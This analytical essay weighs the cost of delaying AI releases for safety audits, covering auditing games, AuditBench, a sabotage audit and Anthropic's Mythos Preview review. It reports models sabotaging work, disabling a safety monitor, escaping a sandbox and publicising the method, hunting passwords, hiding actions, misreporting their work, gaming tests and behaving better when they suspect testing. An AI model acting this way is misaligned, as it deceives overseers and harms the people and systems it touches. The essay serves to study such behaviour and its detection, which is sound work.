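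There are two exceptions. If a check leads a company to repair something that turns out not to be a fault, the repair time counts as delay caused by the check, because nobody would have made the repair without it. The check also causes the delay when a company has promised, or is required by law, to fix anything it finds, including faults it would have preferred to leave alone. A company that cares only about its release date then has a reason not to look.

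Faults that no check has found also cause delays. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) describes a misconfigured test environment from which four Anthropic models got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In both cases the time was spent fixing weaknesses, so an objection to the time spent looking for faults doesn't apply.

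### What a day costs

A developer should accept a delay if what it expects to avoid losing is worth more than the time:

p × d × L > c × D + F

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault that the other tests miss, d is the chance that this check catches such a fault, and L is the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair. On the right, c is the cost of one day's delay, D is the number of calendar days, and F is the expected cost of false alarms. Salaries and computing belong there too, but 100 working days of investigators' time at an assumed $2,000 a day is only $200,000, which is too small to matter here.

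Anthropic is a useful case for estimating c because it has published its revenue. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, which is close to the earlier daily figure.

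Most of that money keeps coming in while a new model waits, because customers keep paying for the existing ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. That figure shows how quickly customers move to new models, but it doesn't measure the revenue lost to a delay, so it would be wrong to count 80% of daily revenue, about $147 million, as the loss for each day of waiting.

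Revenue growth gives a better upper estimate. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, an increase of about $57 million in daily revenue. If the third quarter's new models caused the whole increase, a day without any of them would have cost $57 million. One model probably accounts for less, and some of the growth would have happened anyway. The calculation below keeps the earlier assumption of a tenth of daily revenue, which makes c about $18.4 million.

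The Indian Express reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if customers use less of it, so losing a day's sales may save it very little. The lost profit could therefore be much more than a tenth of the $18.4 million in lost revenue, even though Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half of 2026, because that margin is an average. The loss is smaller if the chips can do something else useful in the meantime, so counting the full revenue favours the manager's side of the argument.

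If a model is released a week late and the next one still arrives on schedule, the late model has a week less to sell, so the company loses some revenue instead of just collecting it later. Wang and Soni quote the prospectus as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

The cost of a day also changes quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts first-quarter revenue at $4.7 billion, or $52 million a day. If c is again assumed to be a tenth of daily revenue, it rose from about $5 million to $18 million in half a year.

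### When the delay pays for itself

Take the one-week delay from the example, so D is 7. For false alarms, assume that one check in 20 holds up a sound model for ten days, which is half a day on average. The right-hand side is then 7.5 × $18.4 million, or about $138 million. This table gives the smallest loss that would justify the week for different assumed values of p and d:

| Chance of a fault that other tests miss (p) | Check catches 20% | Check catches 50% | Check catches 80% |
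|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $138 billion | $55 billion | $35 billion |
| 2% | $35 billion | $14 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 10% | $6.9 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion |

Entries in opposite corners of the table differ by a factor of 80. The revenue figures are uncertain, but they affect the entries much less, since using $57 million a day would roughly triple each one.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, based on the offer price and the shares outstanding. The middle entry, $14 billion, is a little over 1% of that. It seems plausible that a scandal could take 1% off the share price, so on these assumptions a week's delay could be reasonable even for a company run only for its shareholders. For the top-left entry, the fault would have to wipe out an eighth of the company's value.

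Lost sales alone rarely justify a one-week delay. Suppose the only harm from a missed fault is that the company must withdraw the new model for R days while customers return to the old one. Then c cancels from both sides of the condition, leaving p × d × R > 7.5. With p at 2% and d at 50%, the model would have to be off the market for 750 days. Even with p at 10% and d at 80%, it would have to be off the market for 94 days. The case for the delay therefore depends on other losses, such as lawsuits, lost trust and harm to people outside the company.

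If the check fits alongside the other tests, it adds no delay (D is zero), and the only remaining cost is about $9 million for false alarms. The middle entry then falls from $14 billion to about $900 million. Faster methods and earlier set-up can therefore make a check worthwhile even if it gets no better at finding problems.

Two of the assumptions in the table probably make the check look more worthwhile than it is. The first is the value of d. Because p counts only faults that the other tests missed, those faults may be harder than average for any method to detect, in which case a detection rate measured on ordinary faults would be too high. The second is that a team must run either the whole check or none of it. In the example, set-up and the first 100 leads take ten days and cause no delay, so the other 100 leads cause the whole week of delay. A team that starts with its most promising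 leads should therefore weigh that week against only what the later leads add. If they raise d from 40% to 50%, and p is 2%, the loss needed to justify the week is about $64 billion, even before counting false alarms.

On the other side, p may be rising. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's warning that a model's awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation" on judging its safety. If models behave well because they recognise a test, tests of their answers will miss more faults, and a method that doesn't rely on those answers becomes more valuable. Detection rates for such methods are available only for certain kinds of fault, so d is also uncertain.

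A regulator would use a larger L than the company does, because it would count harm to everyone. It would also add to c the value customers lose by waiting, minus the price they would have paid. If L is large enough, almost any delay meets the condition. If a fault could cause $10 trillion of harm (again an assumption), a week is worthwhile when p × d is above roughly 1 in 70,000, and a full year when it is above about 1 in 1,500. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small well enough to choose between a week and a year. A more practical guide is how much each extra day raises the chance of catching the fault, which researchers can measure by planting faults in models and timing the search.

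## What checks have found, and in how much time

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and let others look for it, as Olah's former team did with an image classifier. Because the fault is known, it's clear whether the auditors found it and how long they took. Checks on real releases are harder to judge because nobody knows how many faults the model has. A check can look successful only because the faults it missed haven't come up yet.

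### Auditing games

Anthropic set up the best-known of these games in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. With so few teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again because they know the answer.

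One technique from that game, user persona sampling, doesn't require access to the model's internals. An auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, they won 42% of the time. If runs were independent, just four would include at least one right answer about 43% of the time. With many runs, the hard part was therefore probably recognising the right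 answer, unless most of the agents went wrong in the same way.

Anthropic calls interpretability tools and searching the training data key to winning the 2025 game. In one published run, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score.

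Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or arguing against AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either an ordinary method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

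An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best results came from black-box tools, which use only a model's input and output text. One of these is text completion, in which the model continues a passage of raw text instead of answering a user. Text completion raised the success rate to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote a wide range of passages to continue.

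White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped with one group of models and made things slightly worse for others:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of a white-box tool on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Ordinary | Less than 1 point |
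| Conversations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

Marks and colleagues had also used documents to plant the objective in the 2025 game, which may be one reason interpretability looked so useful there. But training on documents also accounts for much of the 58.0% for text completion, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them if an auditor gives it the opening lines. Neither approach has yet done well against good concealment. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

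For some faults, a good tool saves a lot of work. On one model with the anti-regulation behaviour, the agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the improved text completion. If runs are independent, a team would need about 36 runs with chat alone for a 90% chance of at least one success, but only four with sparse autoencoders. Computers can do 36 runs at once, so the extra machine time hardly matters, but people would have 360 guesses to check instead of 40.

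White-box tools didn't help at all with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. One likely reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues took most of their white-box readings from 50 generic prompts. If none of the prompts comes from an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may never show up in the activations. User persona sampling worked well because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that.

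Even when a tool finds something relevant, the agent may not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. Readings from the autoencoders and activation oracles needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use them. That filtering is part of the set-up work, and some of it may have to be redone for a new kind of model.

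These results favour black-box tools, but they may not generalise, because the researchers checked that each planted behaviour shows up in the model's answers. Reading enough answers will therefore eventually reveal it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers gave models race and gender biases on clinical tasks and had an agent look for them. How often a model mentioned its bias correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the agent found the bias from outputs alone. A model that never mentions its fault would be much harder to catch this way. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

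The detection rates from these games are also biased in the other direction. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are easy to read, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may leave fainter ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The rates are therefore weak estimates of *d*, the term in the break-even condition for the chance of catching a fault.

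### Five models in two hours

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game from January 2026 that comes closer to a real check before a release. The researchers made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two harmless versions. They gave all five to Sam Bowman to audit, a role similar to the one he plays in Anthropic's real audits, without telling him which were which.

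Petri, an automated auditing program, held about 2,100 test conversations based on some 700 instructions. Bowman then had two hours with the results and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. He gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company. Coin tosses would get all five models right once in 32 attempts, so this is decent evidence that the audit works on obvious sabotage, though it comes from a single attempt by one auditor.

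The automated report alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the details were lost when it combined thousands of results into a summary, partly because all five models also misbehaved in other, erratic ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Reading all 2,100 at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. Automation cut the human time to two hours, but the audit would have failed without that human work.

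The saboteur models did not try to hide. One, asked to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. Another mentioned its secret goal in its written reasoning. The audit relied on conversations rather than interpretability, and these were enough to catch such blatant faults. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model that can recognise a test might behave well throughout the audit and sabotage real work later.

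### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

The following month, Anthropic had a more capable model to check, Claude Mythos Preview. The company used to allow internal use of a new model as soon as tests during training looked good, but it introduced a 24-hour review before internal use of this one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) During the review, only a small group of testers could use the model, and staff couldn't yet run it in tools that let it act on the company's systems.

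People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They scaled up the automated audit and ran a second version that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The teams then combined the results into one recommendation for the research leadership.

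The review found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. But it refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and the teams found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. They recommended going ahead, and internal use began on February 24.

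The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. By the time Anthropic published the card on April 7, it had seen a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords, or shut down other people's evaluation jobs when asked to end just one. A few times, they tried to hide what they had done.

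Anthropic lists several reasons why the review missed this. Its automated auditor struggles to imitate the long working sessions in which the incidents occurred. The small group of testers gave the model fewer kinds of work than it would encounter in general use. The short deadline also encouraged the teams to look for the most blatant failures. Only the deadline is purely a matter of time, so a second day of the same tests would probably have helped less than one day of more realistic ones.

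The behaviour was also rare. If something happens at a rate r, a team needs about 3/r samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, so a team would need at least 30,000 samples to have that chance of seeing one. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002%, which raises the number to at least 1.5 million. More chips can produce more samples in the same 24 hours if the sessions are short, but running sessions in parallel doesn't shorten one that takes ten hours.

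Reinforcement learning had given a hint before the review, when the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. Anthropic had noticed similar cheating and was somewhat concerned, but it wasn't clear whether the behaviour would carry over to real work, and spending more time counting such episodes wouldn't have settled that.

Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier version of the model, which would leave more of the 24 hours for testing, and to run more tests in the tools that staff use. The waiting period it announced in November is 14 times as long, so the teams could use it for longer sessions.

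### What Anthropic saw inside the model

The interpretability work on Mythos Preview went well beyond the 24 hours. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It also trained an activation verbalizer, like the one in a natural language autoencoder. The whole alignment assessment, including ordinary tests, took experts many hundreds of hours.

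Some of this work found problems in training, and Anthropic fixed some of them. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then regularly searched samples of training conversations for unusually strong activations. An AI system sorted the results, and people read the most worrying ones. In one case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise had left out the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated. The solution was valid, so the outcome alone gave no reason to flag it. But rewarding the model for ignoring what it took to be a restriction could teach it to ignore others.

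More often, interpretability helped to explain behaviour that was already visible. An early version of one model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it with a range of uncertainty wide enough not to look suspicious. The cover-up was visible in its written reasoning. Its activations suggested that the search had been an accident, because no worrying features were active until the answer appeared. This affects how to fix the model, because one that looks for forbidden answers needs different training from one that conceals a mistake.

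In another case, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used macros anyway and put a line in its code claiming that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a way to mislead whoever checked the work. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning had caused the model to write the line.

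The best-known result, reported in the card's summary, is that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing and applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies. An AI grader then checked the verbalizer's descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test.

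The figure depends on what the researchers count. Only 7.6% of individual replies showed any awareness of a test, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The 29% matches the share of conversations with at least one unspoken sign. An investigation can contain several conversations, and more than half of investigations had a sign in at least one, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

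For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions and found signs of suspicion in seven. So the verbalizer probably doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately, although real work with higher stakes might produce more false signs. A separate probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 29% is a rough estimate.

Suspicion does harm only if it changes what the model does, so the researchers suppressed it by subtracting the relevant direction from the activations while an early version of the model ran. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped with more harmful requests, but stayed below Claude Opus 4.6's normal level. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic had also applied white-box methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and it says the effect of suppression in Mythos Preview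 was in line with earlier models.

This is probably the clearest case where interpretability provides something that extra time couldn't. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, another month of the same tests produces more of the same misleading behaviour. Suppressing that recognition shows researchers roughly how misleading the original results were. The problem remains because they can only suppress the signs of recognition they have found, and suppressing more makes the model's output degenerate.

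### Later models and other developers

Since then, incidents have changed Anthropic's public estimate of the risk more than white-box findings have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cites greater uncertainty after the disclosures that models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The estimate was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

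More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a fee to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal. It had again discovered the actions by monitoring what its models did.

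The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a secured computer that had been deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of cases, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so this looks like a big improvement. But both new models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the drop since Mythos 5.1 could come from models recognising the test. Repeating the test with the suspicion suppressed would help to show how much.

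Anthropic again rated the risk as low, based on monitoring, external tests and interpretability together. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that the company's assessments against its risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". If no rule connects a finding to a decision, an outsider can't easily tell what a given check contributed, or whether the company would have decided differently without it.

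Other companies' disclosures are harder to compare, because publishing a tool such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is different from reporting what a white-box check found in a model before release. The best-known public dispute about OpenAI's testing has been over how long it takes.

### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers just days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report. People involved called the tests less thorough and short of resources, and attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

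Another complaint was that OpenAI had reportedly run a test it had committed to only on older models. In this test, the company trains a model further on dangerous material, such as biology relevant to weapons, to see how capable a determined user could make it. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. A former employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

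OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

Automation could plausibly explain much of the reduction. Treutlein and colleagues' audit did weeks' worth of reading in two hours, and a larger team can do the same work in fewer days. The method also matters when effort is fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agents all stopped at 25,000 tokens, but their success rates ranged from 22.3% with a tool meant to make the model more honest to 58.0% with the best text-completion method. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, so the agents wasted effort on false leads.

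However, OpenAI's reply doesn't answer the complaint about further training. Running other tests faster doesn't make up for skipping one. OpenAI could also measure whether the checkpoints were close enough to the final model, since calling them "nearly identical" doesn't establish which differences matter. The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show whether the scenarios were realistic and varied, or whether the ones that matter were included. A list of the tests OpenAI ran on each model, with the rate at which each test catches planted faults, would do more to settle the argument.

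Time does matter for long sessions, for experiments that depend on one another, and for faults so rare that only widespread use reveals them. Early versions of Mythos Preview had their worst incidents in the six weeks between the start of internal use and publication of the card. A small group testing for six weeks might not have caught them, because the variety of real work exposed the model to the situations that triggered them. But the people who found the faults were also exposed to them, which was tolerable when the harm was a deleted evaluation job and wouldn't be if it were the theft of a set of weights.

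### Whether looking inside can ever be reliable

A common argument for interpretability is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give testers the answers they want, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. If this is right, developers can't know whether the model is safe without looking inside it, however much ordinary testing they do, and spending two weeks on the check seems worthwhile.

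Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but argued against it in a personal capacity in 2025. He agrees that outputs are unreliable evidence about a deceptive model, but objects that people who make the argument hold output tests to a much stricter standard than interpretability, which also has deep problems. Even its best tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in situations nobody has foreseen.

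Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Auditing games are far from demonstrating that. Even a method that never failed would need about 3,000 wins in a row to establish a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, and AuditBench has only 56 models. The method would also have been tested only on planted faults. Nanda allows that a breakthrough, or a great deal of research done by AI systems, could make that reliability achievable.

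He concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods. They can read a model's written reasoning, set traps for it, question many copies and compare the answers, and look inside it. Interpretability is useful in this mix if it fails in different cases from the other methods. Suppose that output tests miss 20% of serious faults and an interpretability check misses 60%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 12%. If the check catches only faults that the output tests also catch, the two together still miss 20%, and the time spent on the check is wasted.

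AuditBench has examples close to both extremes. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles made the anti-regulation behaviour much easier to find, but so did the better black-box tools, and user persona sampling found the behaviour that white-box tools missed completely. The emptied files and the unspoken suspicion of tests in Mythos Preview are better evidence of independence. Under the break-even condition, a check that catches half of the missed faults can justify a week, so a developer doesn't need 99.9%.

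The greater danger is that people trust a clean result too much. If a model has a 2% chance of a serious fault and a check catches 20% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.6%. If staff then give the model a quarter more access to important systems, and the risk grows in proportion, the benefit is gone. If the check caught half of such faults, access would have to double to cancel the benefit. This worry is realistic because developers do give well-behaved models more freedom. Anthropic came to use Mythos Preview widely, often with more access and less human supervision than earlier models, because it seemed so reliable. Anthropic learned of many of the problems its review had missed by continuing to monitor the model afterwards.

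## Safety measures that add work to training

The manager's complaint about a slow interpretability check applies equally to other safety measures. It applies most strongly to those that run during training, because they use the training chips. If slowing training were reason enough to reject a measure, developers would have to stop training models on human feedback. A useful version of the objection therefore needs a limit on acceptable overhead. Researchers have measured overheads from under 1% of a training run to several times the compute of the stage involved.

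### From computing power to calendar time

Percentages of computing power are hard to compare with a two-week wait, but there is a rough way to convert them. Algorithms and data improve, so developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of g a year. A developer whose safety measure multiplies the cost of training by x, and whose budget is fixed, can match today's best model without the measure once efficiency has improved by x. After t years it has improved by g^t, so

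t = ln(x) / ln(g)

| Cost of the safety measure | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more computing power | 9 days | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 5% more | 44 days | 16 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| 5 times as much | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 100 times as much | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

Training some models designed to be interpretable could realistically take 100 times as much computing power. That adds almost 2,000 times as much computing power as a 5% overhead does, but because efficiency gains compound, they take only about 94 times as long to offset it.

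The formula also changes how the overheads of successive runs add up. In the earlier example of ten 100-day runs, a 10% overhead made the tenth model 100 days late because the developer let every run overrun. If it keeps each run to 100 days and accepts slightly weaker models, then with g at 3 each model is about 32 days behind where it would have been, and the tenth is no further behind than the first. (This assumes that the weaker models don't slow the research on their successors.)

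The estimates of g are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale of ability, C, and fits the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where F is training computation, k measures how much ability rises with computation when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Its estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

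Estimates of g from the three families range from 1 to 50. The central estimate is 4 from Llama 2 alone and 20 from Llama 3.1. The researchers find the figure of 20 suspicious but have no strong reason to exclude it. If g is 1, ln(g) is zero, so a developer with a fixed budget never makes up even a 1% overhead.

Other methods mostly give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This measures the efficiency of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. That figure includes gains from post-training, but its estimate of the effect of extra computation relies on just two model families. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a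 post revised in February 2026, lists the *Price of Progress* figure alongside a guess of about 4 by Amodei and an older estimate that the requirement halves every eight months, which makes g about 2.8.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the other extreme. It tracks the least computation that any model has used to reach a given level of ability. The resulting rate is arguably the right one for a developer trying to catch up to a rival, since that developer can copy what the rival has published. But newer models may score well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, which would make 60× too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and suggests that most of the gains may come from better data rather than better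 algorithms.

The value of g may differ between developers. An earlier study estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. The largest improvement they studied was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which language models now use. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the required performance increased. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year, and a hundredfold gain to a factor of 1.5. A 5% overhead would therefore delay a large developer by about three weeks and a small one by at least six.

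Budgets also grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has risen 4.1-fold a year. If a developer's budget grows at that rate and g is 3, its effective computation grows about 12-fold a year, and a 5% overhead sets it back only a week. The figures below use g = 3 and a fixed budget, which is fairly generous to the manager.

### Training on human feedback

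Leike guessed that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That converts only loosely to between 16 and 61 days, because his figure includes salaries and payments to human raters as well as computing power.

Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with 135 times as many weights. For the same amount of text, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so GPT-3 needed about 135 times as much. If more computation were the only way to improve a model, efficiency gains would take about 4.5 years to provide a 135-fold increase. By this measure, human feedback saved far more time than it took.

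That measure favours InstructGPT, though, because it covers how well answers suit users' requests, and the small InstructGPT contained less knowledge than the large GPT-3. The comparison is also with a model that had only pretraining, which hardly any company would now sell as an assistant. A developer would do most of this training for commercial reasons anyway, so the safety overhead is only the part it would otherwise leave out, such as collecting judgements about dangerous requests. Objectors who count the whole cost as safety overhead are including product development. Someone who cites InstructGPT to show that safety measures recover their cost makes a similar mistake by crediting safety with the benefits of product development, which a measure that customers don't notice won't bring.

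### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, so that the models would not learn about the subject from that data. Running a classifier on every document would have been wasteful, so they first screened the documents for keywords that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few keywords to need further checking. A small classifier then identified which of the rest to remove.

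The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, which converts to about three days. The filtering actually took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

Filtering should add a smaller percentage to the compute needed for larger models. The compute for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights. With the same text and classifier, filtering would add about 0.08% for a model ten times as large. Developers can also filter text before the training chips are free and reuse it for later models, so those who plan ahead may lose no time.

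O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. The models also resisted attempts to restore the filtered knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. This resistance matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

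However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example from a web search. Adding another safeguard helped, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filters also remove harmless text. The researchers' stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with enough keywords, about 8% of the pretraining data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), only 44% of what such a filter removes is hazardous, so it also removes four or five harmless documents from every hundred in the pretraining data. This most affects people who want the model's help with legitimate biology.

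### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, wanted a method that tolerates labelling mistakes. They train the model on the dangerous material but confine what it learns from it to a small set of weights, which they later delete. Their work builds on gradient routing. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight, and gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the training data being processed.

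Their version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as dangerous, only the removable weights change.
- On some of the text labelled as safe, the removable weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

The last group will contain some dangerous text that the labels missed, and a filter would let the model learn from it in full. With masking, the model tends to process such text using the removable weights, because they already hold related knowledge, so most of the learning ends up there. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much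 Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

Their more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Masking slightly worsened the model's predictions on other subjects, and the researchers calculated how much extra computation would make up for this. They give 6% in one place and 5% in another, or between 16 and 19 days. Simple filtering slightly improved predictions on other subjects, because the computation saved on biology was used for them instead. The argument for masking despite the extra computation is that it removed more biology than even a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, while keeping more of what the model had learned from those subjects. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of further training after either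 masking or strict filtering, but only 13 million after a standard method of making a finished model forget.

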